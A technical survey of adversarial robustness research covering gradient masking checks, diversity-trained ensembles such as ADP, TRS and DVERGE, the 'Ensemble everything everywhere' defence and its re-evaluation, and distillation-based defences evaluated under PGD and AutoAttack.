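They scored each attack by comparing its whole curve with the best curve that all the attacks in their pool could produce together. Under the L∞ norm, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models, but the average scores were close, at 99.6% for their combination and about 99.2% for AutoAttack. At the standard budget alone, their combination was at least as strong on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. This is reassuring about AutoAttack at the budgets people use it for, but the new method has the advantage of showing the rest of the curve. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking as the budget changed.

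The new combination would be a bad choice for testing a defence like distillation because it contains only white-box gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues say that it does not faithfully evaluate models that mask their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to test such models.

The same paper gives recent robustness figures for the better models. Most of its 30 models come from RobustBench, the usual public ranking, which uses AutoAttack. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies on 1,000 images per dataset.

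| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model from Mądry's laboratory | Best of the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.0% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 32.2% | 53.9% |

With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about three points. The 30 models are a selection, so others may score higher. The ImageNet figures are not comparable with the 55.7% that Xie and colleagues reported in 2018. The perturbation budget here is a quarter of theirs, and the attacks only need to cause any error, which is much easier than forcing a chosen class. Even the best CIFAR-10 model in this group fails on about a third of images at 8/255, and all the models rely on some form of adversarial training.

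### Checking the two defences for gradient masking

The table below applies the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed in 2018 to the older results, and adds a PGD-trained network for comparison. The single-step figures are for ImageNet and the PGD figures mostly for CIFAR-10, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Warning sign | Defensive distillation | Single-step adversarial training | PGD adversarial training |
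|---|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than several | No. Both failed at first | No. Step-LL error 26.6%, two-step 58.3% | No. FGSM leaves 56.1% accuracy, 20-step PGD 45.8% |
| Transferred images do more damage than white-box ones | Yes. FGSM worked only when made on a substitute | Yes. Step-LL error 36.3% transferred, 26.6% white-box | No. 7-step PGD leaves 64.2% transferred, 50.0% white-box |
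| Random search finds what gradients miss | No known test | Partly. A random first step raised the error to 64.8% | No. 100,000 random starts gave no outliers |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attack | Yes, wherever the gradient is zero | Yes. Step-LL accuracy 73.5% at a budget of 2, 73.9% at 16 | No. Accuracy falls to zero |

The transfer test reveals gradient masking in both older defences, and it was available to their developers. Comparing single-step with multi-step attacks would not have revealed the masking in either, so no single test is enough. A network trained on single-step adversarial examples shows signs of masking only under single-step attacks. Under PGD it shows almost none, because PGD finds the adversarial examples.

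A defence can also pass these tests and still not be robust. Tramèr and colleagues trained an Inception v3 model with adversarial examples from three pre-trained models. It passed the transfer test under Step-LL, but multi-step attacks could easily fool it by using its gradients.

The problem with logit pairing was harder to detect. Its reported accuracy was lower under white-box attack (27.9%) than under black-box attack (46.7%), as it should be. None of the checks on the list would have revealed the problem, but running PGD until the loss stopped rising did.

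## Since 2019: ensembles whose members are trained to fail differently

Ensemble adversarial training uses several networks to supply training examples, but the defender deploys only one. A deployed ensemble runs several networks on every image and combines their answers, usually by averaging their probabilities. Since 2019, researchers have tried to make these ensembles robust by training the members to make different mistakes.

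Suppose an ensemble has three members, and each gives the right class a probability of 90%. If a perturbation completely fools one of them, the right class still averages about 60%, so the ensemble's answer doesn't change. If it makes two members 80% confident in the same wrong class, that class averages at least 53% and the ensemble fails. If the two are instead 80% confident in different wrong classes, each of those classes averages roughly 27% and the right class at least 30%, so the ensemble can still be right.

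Ensemble members with only ordinary training rarely disagree in this way. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested ensembles that return the output of a randomly chosen member. Standard PGD was extremely effective against them because the members shared an architecture and the perturbations PGD found worked on all of them.

### Training members to disagree

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make the members' wrong answers differ. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), removes the true class from each member's probabilities, scales the rest to length 1, and uses the results as the columns of a matrix M. The training loss is

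Σₖ L(Fₖ, y) − α · H(F̄) − β · log det(MᵀM)

The first term adds up the members' cross-entropy losses. H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities F̄, and it is higher when those probabilities are more even. The determinant measures how much the members differ on the wrong classes. For two members it equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their columns. The determinant is 0 if the two members spread their wrong-class probability identically and 1 if they put it on entirely different classes.

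With ten classes, three members and the paper's settings (α = 2, β = 0.5), the loss is lowest when each member gives the true class a probability of about 59% and splits the rest among three wrong classes that no other member uses. That amounts to heavy label smoothing, and Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term alone affects the averaged probabilities in much the same way as label smoothing. The loss is computed only on clean images, so it doesn't directly control how the members' outputs change under attack.

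Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients instead. If two members' losses rise in the same direction, one perturbation can fool both. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalizes this:

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b) )

The sum runs over all pairs of members a and b, and the most similar pair contributes the most. Kariyappa and Qureshi added half of this penalty to the members' average cross-entropy.

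Misaligned gradients hinder an attacker who targets one member more than they hinder one who targets them all. If two members' gradients have equal size and are at right angles, a small step along one gradient raises that member's loss and leaves the other's unchanged. A step of the same L2 length halfway between the gradients raises both losses, each by 71% as much. With three members at right angles, a step equally between all three gradients raises each loss by 58% as much. A white-box attacker therefore needs only a somewhat larger perturbation to raise every member's loss by the original amount.

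*TRS* (2021) reached a similar conclusion through theory. It proves an upper bound on the probability that a targeted perturbation made on a network F also fools a network G:

P ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( m − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on clean images, and m is the smallest loss either network has for the attacker's chosen class on a clean image. B is the largest gradient size, S is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients, and β limits how fast the gradients change with the image.

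Making identical gradients perpendicular lowers S from 1 to 0 and the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71. Halving B halves the whole term. The bound therefore suggests that shrinking the gradients matters more than misaligning them. Smaller gradients also make each individual network harder to fool.

The TRS method adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(∇L_F, ∇L_G)| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ of ( ‖∇L_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖₂ )

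The absolute value favours perpendicular gradients over opposite gradients, which would make the members contradict each other. The second penalty uses PGD to search for the nearby point where the gradients are largest.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained the members on one another's adversarial examples. Suppose one training image, x, shows a dog and another, xₛ, shows a ship. For member j, the method changes the ship within a budget until one of the member's inner layers, fⱼ, responds to it much as it does to the dog:

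x′ⱼ = argmin over ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖²

The image still looks like a ship, but member j tends to classify it as a dog. The other members then learn to classify it as a ship, so member i minimizes

Σ over j ≠ i of L(θᵢ, x′ⱼ, yₛ)

DVERGE's training resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that the source networks aren't fixed, because every member is both a source and a network in training. A member never trains on its own adversarial examples, so it can keep weaknesses that the others don't share.

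### Why the first attacks on ADP failed

Pang and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of three small ResNets. At a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, less than a third of the usual 8/255, ADP raised accuracy under PGD from 23.4% to 48.4%. At 0.02, it raised accuracy from 6.6% to 30.4% under PGD and from 36.5% to 61.7% under FGSM. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the 48.4% to 0%. They saw nothing in the loss function that should mask gradients, and suspected that the attack had simply stopped too soon. It had taken ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. An attack that starts at the original image can then reach the edge of the budget at a given pixel only if all ten steps go the same way. They strengthened the attack in stages:

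| Attack on ADP at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original tests | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

The Brendel–Bethge attack, which approaches the original from a distant misclassified image, helped with the images that PGD found difficult.

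At a budget of 0.02, ADP had higher accuracy than adversarial training under I-FGSM (31.0% to 27.8%) but lower accuracy under PGD (30.4% to 32.8%). Tramèr and colleagues had noticed that ADP appeared to win by 30.4% to 27.8%, but that comparison sets ADP's PGD result against adversarial training's I-FGSM result. Their suspicion was still reasonable, since ADP came close to adversarial training without ever training on adversarial examples.

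The undefended ensemble's 23.4% also suggested that the attack was too weak. Yang and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps from five random starts and measured 1.1% accuracy for an ordinary three-member ensemble and 9.3% for ADP.

The entropy term alone produced about four-fifths of ADP's apparent gain, raising accuracy under the original PGD attack from 23.4% to 43.2%. Fu and colleagues' smoothed networks had also done well under ordinary PGD but failed under stronger attacks.

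Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Each member learned to answer a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the ensemble chose the class whose list of answers best matched the members' outputs. The reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. The code applied a sigmoid function and then logarithms to the outputs, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and a logarithm and used a better loss, which reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. They reduced it to below 5% by targeting every wrong class, with five restarts each.

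### Resistance to transferred attacks

These methods all try to stop adversarial examples from transferring between members. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if ADP reduces transfer, black-box attacks on it should fail. Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of ensemble this way. They used ordinary ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, with techniques including momentum and input diversity, and counted an image as robust only if the target classified all 30 correctly. The table shows accuracy for ensembles of eight small ResNets on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255.

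| Training | Clean | Transferred, 0.01 | Transferred, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 21.2% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 92.4% | 75.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

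ADP gave no protection against transferred adversarial images at a perturbation size of 0.03. It also did slightly better against white-box attacks than against transferred ones, which suggests some gradient masking.

DVERGE does improve robustness. At a perturbation size of 0.01, it beat adversarial training against transferred adversarial images, and its clean accuracy was almost 12 points higher. In a three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. DVERGE also passed the check that ADP had failed: raising the number of white-box PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

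However, much of this resistance depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. When Yang and colleagues made the adversarial images on separately trained DVERGE ensembles, accuracy at 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. For gradient alignment it fell from 21.7% to 5.4%.

White-box attacks at the usual budget still fool DVERGE on about nine images in ten. *TRS* reports that its own method has 50.5% accuracy under PGD at 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02, compared with 37.1% and 10.5% for DVERGE. But Yang and colleagues' three-member ensemble with PGD adversarial training kept 69.1% and 59.2% accuracy at those budgets. The comparison across papers seems fair, because Yang and colleagues' figures for three-member DVERGE, 37.4% and 10.2%, nearly match those in *TRS*.

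*TRS* also tested the gradient-similarity penalty without the penalty on gradient size. This version had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 0.02 but 0.0% under 50-step PGD at only 0.01. As expected from the geometry, perpendicular gradients alone gave no protection against this iterative white-box attack.

### Adversarially trained members

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% and accuracy on transferred images at 0.03 from 74.9% to 76.8%, but lowered white-box accuracy at 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the networks' limited capacity, since a member that learns more of the fragile features has less room for robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining many other defences with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone.

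Kariyappa and Qureshi combined gradient alignment with ensemble adversarial training, using a fixed network to supply training examples for a deployed ensemble. They tested five ResNets on CIFAR-10 against five attacks transferred from another ensemble. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging attack.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
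| Gradient alignment | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Ensemble adversarial training did better than gradient alignment and reduced clean accuracy less. Gradient alignment still added 5 points at the smaller budget and 16 at the larger one. These tests included no white-box attacks, so they are evidence only about transfer attacks.

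*LOTOS* (2024) notes that newer ensemble methods include adversarial training, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes some that train against a variety of publicly available models. Others save time by training on faster but weaker attacks, so they may fail as single-step training did.

An ensemble of eight takes eight times as much computation per image as one member, so the fairest comparison would be with a single network that uses the same total computation. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles only with other ensembles, but their results suggest that extra members add little when the ensemble is adversarially trained. Going from three members to eight raised white-box accuracy at 0.03 from 48.2% to 48.9% with adversarial training, and from 2.2% to 10.7% with DVERGE. DVERGE saves little training time compared with adversarial training. On one graphics card, a three-member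 ensemble took 1 hour with ordinary training, 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 hours with adversarial training.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A single network can also act as an ensemble if several of its layers make their own predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, observed that an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a car often leaves its intermediate layers still representing mostly a dog. They attached a classifier to each of several layers and combined the predictions. Their network also takes in four versions of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

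A plain average would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly. Suppose three layers give dog and car the logits (4, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 20). The averages are 2.3 for dog and 6.7 for car, so the answer is car. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, works in three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits. The example becomes (0, −4), (0, −3) and (−20, 0).
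2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers. Here both are already 0.
3. For each class, take the median score, or a fixed rank such as the third highest. The medians are 0 for dog and −3 for car, so the answer is dog.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their network's accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. Attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognize as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized that a model with this property will also be robust.

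In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found severe gradient masking. The random changes made the loss surface extremely spiky. CrossMax also hid useful gradients, probably because only a few layers determine each class's score at any moment, and which layers do so can change abruptly. To test the original attack, they altered the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one for only 60% of the images.

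They then attacked a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and transferred the resulting images to the original network. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset. Each row adds to the PGD attack above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
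| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the attack ran in several stages and applied the 8/255 limit to each stage separately, so the total change could far exceed it. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found the error and reported changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort and now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

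Fort maintained that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the budget. Ordinary networks usually score close to zero, so an accuracy of 11% fits that description even with a margin of error of about six points. But it is less than a fifth of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. Fort also argued that attacks within the budget on strong versions of the defence often match human perception, and that researchers should reconsider how they measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were recognizable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. They concluded that recognizable perturbations are not a reliable sign of robustness.

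Zhang and colleagues tested only the version with public training code, which has no adversarial training. The 78% and 51% came from non-public models, so their test doesn't show how much adversarial training adds to the defence.

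## Since 2017: distillation after the break, from soft labels to robust teachers

Researchers kept using distillation as a defence after Carlini and Wagner broke the original method. Some applied high-temperature distillation to malware detectors, text classifiers and game-playing agents. Others kept the teacher and student but adversarially trained the teacher first, so that it had some robustness to transfer to the student.

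### Malware detectors

In June 2016, a month before the break, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues ran an early test outside image classification. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, they trained networks to tell malicious Android apps from harmless ones. Their data covered 129,013 apps, each described by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to use the camera. They attacked the networks with a version of JSMA that could add at most 20 features per app. It removed none, and added only features that take an extra line in the app's manifest file, so the malware still worked.

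On the main network, with two layers of 200 units, the attack got 63% to 69% of the detected malware past the classifier. Distillation cut this to 38.5% at best, but the network then missed more unaltered malware. An undistilled network with layers of 200 and 10 units did at least as well in two of three training runs, letting through 35% to 37% of the attacked malware with similar overall accuracy.

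Like the 2015 test, the attack followed the derivatives of the softmax output and didn't divide the logits by T. It also stopped if no feature it could add had a positive derivative, which happens when a saturated softmax rounds all the derivatives to zero. The true share of malware that could evade the distilled network may therefore be higher.

Grosse and colleagues could not explain why distillation helped less here than on images. One possible reason is that the soft labels came from classifiers already trained at T = 1, whereas the original procedure trains both networks at the high temperature. Suppose a classifier trained at T = 1 gives an app logits of (5, 0). At T = 20 the soft label is 56% to 44%, and the second network can match it at T = 20 with the same logits. In the original procedure, the first network's logits would have grown to about (100, 0), and the second network would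 have learned to match those. Without that growth, the softmax saturates much less and hides less of the gradient from the attack.

Researchers kept studying defensive distillation after it was broken. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017) tested it at temperatures of 2 and 10 and found that adversarial changes had much less effect on the network distilled at 10, though masked gradients would produce the same pattern.

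### Text classifiers

Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, found that defensive distillation had almost no benefit on text. They trained small convolutional networks to sort news articles into four categories and to rate Amazon film reviews as good or bad, using temperatures from 10 to 40. Their attack ranks the words by the size of the gradient, then deletes, inserts or replaces one word at a time. In one case, inserting "Yukos", the name of a Russian oil company, into a report on an Olympic basketball game changed the network's answer from Sports to World.

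The attack succeeded about 98% of the time without distillation and 96% to 98% of the time with it. The median number of changes stayed at 2 for news and rose from 3 to 4 for reviews. Distillation also lowered the review classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%.

This attack doesn't correct for logit scaling, but it hardly needs to, because multiplying every gradient by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of the words. Soll and colleagues give a similar explanation, that their attack uses the gradient only to judge which words matter. There may also have been little masking to overcome, since they too trained the first network in the ordinary way. Their transfer test avoids the question of masking because it used news articles altered to fool an undistilled network. These articles also fooled the distilled networks 32% to 34% of the time, compared with 37% for a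 second undistilled network.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. "Distillation" in this field often means policy distillation, which copies a trained agent's policy into a smaller network or merges several policies into one. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted policy distillation into a defence that needs no adversarial examples. One term of its loss widens the gap between the probability of the teacher's chosen action and the probabilities of the others, and a second penalizes sensitivity to the input.

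According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), the second term limits the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Larger logits could widen the gap and shrink that gradient without changing any actions, so a convincing test would need an attack that isn't affected by scaling the logits.

The same survey still lists defensive distillation as one of five classes of defence but says it must be combined with others, such as adversarial training. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same advice. This advice is milder than Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation added almost no value.

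### The recipe in November 2026

Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine distillation with an ensemble in *E-SMAD*. They train a teacher at T = 20, then train three students with the same architecture and average the students' logits. Each student uses a different temperature for each class. With a range of 20 to 29, the true class always gets 20 and the other nine classes get 21 to 29 in a random order that varies between students. The table shows how often white-box attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10.

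| Attack | Teacher | Students at 2–11 | Students at 10–19 | Students at 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.8% | 87.8% | 63.3% | 34.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% | 40.5% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows look like the 2015 results, with attack success falling steeply as the temperature rises. Naseem and colleagues do not list division of the logits by the temperature among their attack settings. I-FGSM and PGD had the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the main difference should be PGD's random start. At the highest temperatures, PGD succeeded more than twice as often as I-FGSM, which suggests that the gradient was of little use at the original image but more useful a short distance away.

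The ensemble contributed very little. At the highest temperatures, FGSM fooled the individual students 36.4% of the time on average and the ensemble 34.9% of the time. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 26/255, so these figures can't be compared with results at 8/255.

On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the ensemble only 30.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack ran for at most 100 steps in each round and probably stopped too soon. It normally has no fixed perturbation budget, and in 2016 it succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. Naseem and colleagues conclude that strong attacks remain an open challenge for their method. A simpler explanation is that the weak attacks failed because of masked gradients. Rerunning those attacks with rescaled logits would test this.

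### Robust teachers and clean images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, began by testing distillation from an ordinary teacher. They distilled a ResNet-18 at T = 30 into another ResNet-18 and into MobileNetV2, a small network suited to phones. The teacher and both students had more than 93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

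They then used adversarially trained teachers but still trained the students only on clean images. In the table, "robust" means accuracy under the same PGD attack. WRN-34-10 is a WideResNet with 34 layers, each ten times the usual width.

| Teacher and its training | Teacher, robust | Student | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 44.5% | ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 40.1% |
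| ResNet-18, PGD | 44.5% | MobileNetV2 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| WRN-34-10, PGD | 45.8% | MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 56.6% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.7% |

Students distilled from the ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness without training on adversarial examples. Distilling on clean images took about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 41 for adversarial training.

The larger teachers passed on much less robustness. The third student reached 92.5% on clean images, well above its teacher's 84.4% and close to what ordinary training gives, which suggests a reason. The teacher had probably fitted the training images so closely that its soft labels for them were almost hard labels, and the student learned little else. In another experiment that supports this explanation, giving the true labels a weight of just 5% in the loss raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18's MobileNetV2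 student to 91.6% on clean images and lowered it to 9.7% under PGD.

Matching a teacher's outputs on clean images also doesn't determine the student's outputs on inputs between those images. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. The paper adds a penalty that aligns the student's input gradients with the teacher's, and proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained this way is at least as robust as the teacher.

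### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' own remedy was to put adversarial examples into the student's training. With S for the student, R for the robust teacher and both networks' logits divided by T, the loss of adversarially robust distillation (ARD) is

α · T² · KL( S(x + δ), R(x) ) + (1 − α) · L( S(x), y )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term compares the student's output on an adversarial image with the teacher's output on the clean original. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients that come from dividing the logits by T. The second term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes this term.

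The perturbation δ comes from a 10-step PGD attack meant to raise the student's loss on the true label. The teacher receives no adversarial images, so the defender can compute its outputs once and store them. In tests, giving the teacher the adversarial images as well lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

ARD is adversarial training with the teacher's soft labels in place of hard ones. In defensive distillation, neither network trains on adversarial examples, and the teacher has no robustness to pass on. With the TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached 82.6% accuracy on clean images and 50.4% under PGD. The same network reached 80.5% and 46.9% when trained with PGD and no teacher. The student's lead of about 3.5 points under PGD held when the attack ran for 1,000 steps.

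Most of a student's robustness under ARD comes from training on adversarial examples. A MobileNetV2 student reached 44.6% accuracy under PGD even when its ResNet-18 teacher had no robustness, compared with 50.2% when the ResNet-18 teacher was PGD-trained.

### Successors under AutoAttack

Goldblum and colleagues worked before AutoAttack existed. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used AutoAttack to compare ARD with several successors, including their own method, SAAD. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. IGDM is an earlier method that also passes on information about the teacher's gradients.

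| Method | Teacher | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | None | 84.3% | 40.9% |
| TRADES | None | 82.7% | 46.5% |
| ARD | WRN-94-16 | 84.6% | 41.7% |
| IGDM | WRN-94-16 | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| SAAD | WRN-94-16 | 84.3% | 50.3% |
| ARD | WRN-34-20 | 85.6% | 48.8% |
| IGDM | WRN-34-20 | 85.3% | 52.6% |
| SAAD | WRN-34-20 | 85.8% | 52.7% |

The WRN-94-16 teacher is far more robust, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and Chung give a figure for the other teacher only in a version half as wide, WRN-34-10, which has 56.9%. Yet the less robust teacher produced better students with every method, and with the more robust one, both older methods did worse than TRADES without a teacher. For ARD and IGDM, the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method.

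The size of the gain over training without a teacher is less certain. Lee and Chung measured 48.8% for their TRADES baseline under 20-step PGD. *CIARD* (2025) reports 52.4% for the same architecture and number of steps, using the best weights saved during training. Lee and Chung's baseline probably uses the final weights, by which point the model has lost some robustness. SAAD's lead over the higher figure under PGD would be about one point with the stronger teacher and five with the weaker one.

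### Two teachers, or a smaller one

*CIARD* uses two teachers at once: a clean one, C, with high accuracy and no robustness, and a robust one, R. Writing x′ for the adversarial image, the student minimizes

α · KL( S(x), C(x) ) + β · KL( S(x′), R(x′) ) − λ · Push( S(x′), C(x′) )

The first two terms train the student to copy C on clean images and R on adversarial ones. The last term rewards the student for differing from C on the adversarial images that C misclassifies. After 50 of the 300 training rounds, the robust teacher also trains on the new adversarial images, because its accuracy on them would otherwise decline.

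For CIFAR-10, the teachers were a ResNet-56 and a TRADES-trained WRN-34-10. The main results measure robustness against 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack, so they are probably somewhat too high.

| Student | Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, no teacher | 83.0% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIARD | 88.9% | 51.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES, no teacher | 78.0% | 49.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIARD | 89.5% | 47.7% |

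The students gained 6 to 12 points of clean accuracy and lost about one point of robustness, which may be a good trade but does not make the network more robust. The method ranks first in the paper's PGD comparison on CIFAR-10 because the ranking averages clean and robust accuracy. The paper also tests a query attack, Square Attack, but with only 100 queries, compared with thousands in AutoAttack.

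In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual sizes by training a small guide network, ResNet-18, alongside a larger target network, WRN-34-10. The target learns to match the guide's outputs on clean images when given adversarial ones, while the guide learns from both the true labels and the target's outputs on adversarial images. They found that the target became more robust when the guide's clean accuracy was moderately low, and less robust when it was outside that range. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends distillation to networks with provable robustness.

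### Whether soft labels help

A high temperature is not enough to make a student robust. Students distilled from an ordinary teacher at T = 30 had no robustness to PGD, and models trained with the heavy label smoothing that Fu and colleagues tested had almost none under strong attacks. Temperature makes little difference even with a robust teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled their PGD-trained ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2 on clean images, the student's robust accuracy was 35.4% at T = 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100. In the 2015 tests, by contrast, nearly all of the apparent protection came from the high temperature.

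Soft labels seem to help in adversarial training if they express real uncertainty. Lee and Chung compared two teachers with nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy, 64.2% and 63.4%, but their students reached 50.9% and 41.1%. The second teacher was extremely confident even on images that the student's attack had altered. Its student suffered from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. That student lost 7.0 points under PGD between its best and final weights, while the first teacher's student lost 0.2.

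The two teachers also differ in other ways, so Lee and Chung gradually mixed the true labels into the better teacher's outputs. The more confident the labels became, the more the student's predictions under attack depended on which training images it had seen, and this instability accompanied robust overfitting. This is fairly direct evidence that the softness of the labels matters, because the teacher stayed the same.

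SAAD builds on this by weighting each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial version of it. If the teacher splits its probability 60% to 40% between two classes, the weight is 0.67. If the split is 99.9% to 0.1%, the weight is 0.008, so the image has little effect on training. With the strongest teacher, this weighting reduced the loss due to overfitting from 5.4 points to 0.9.
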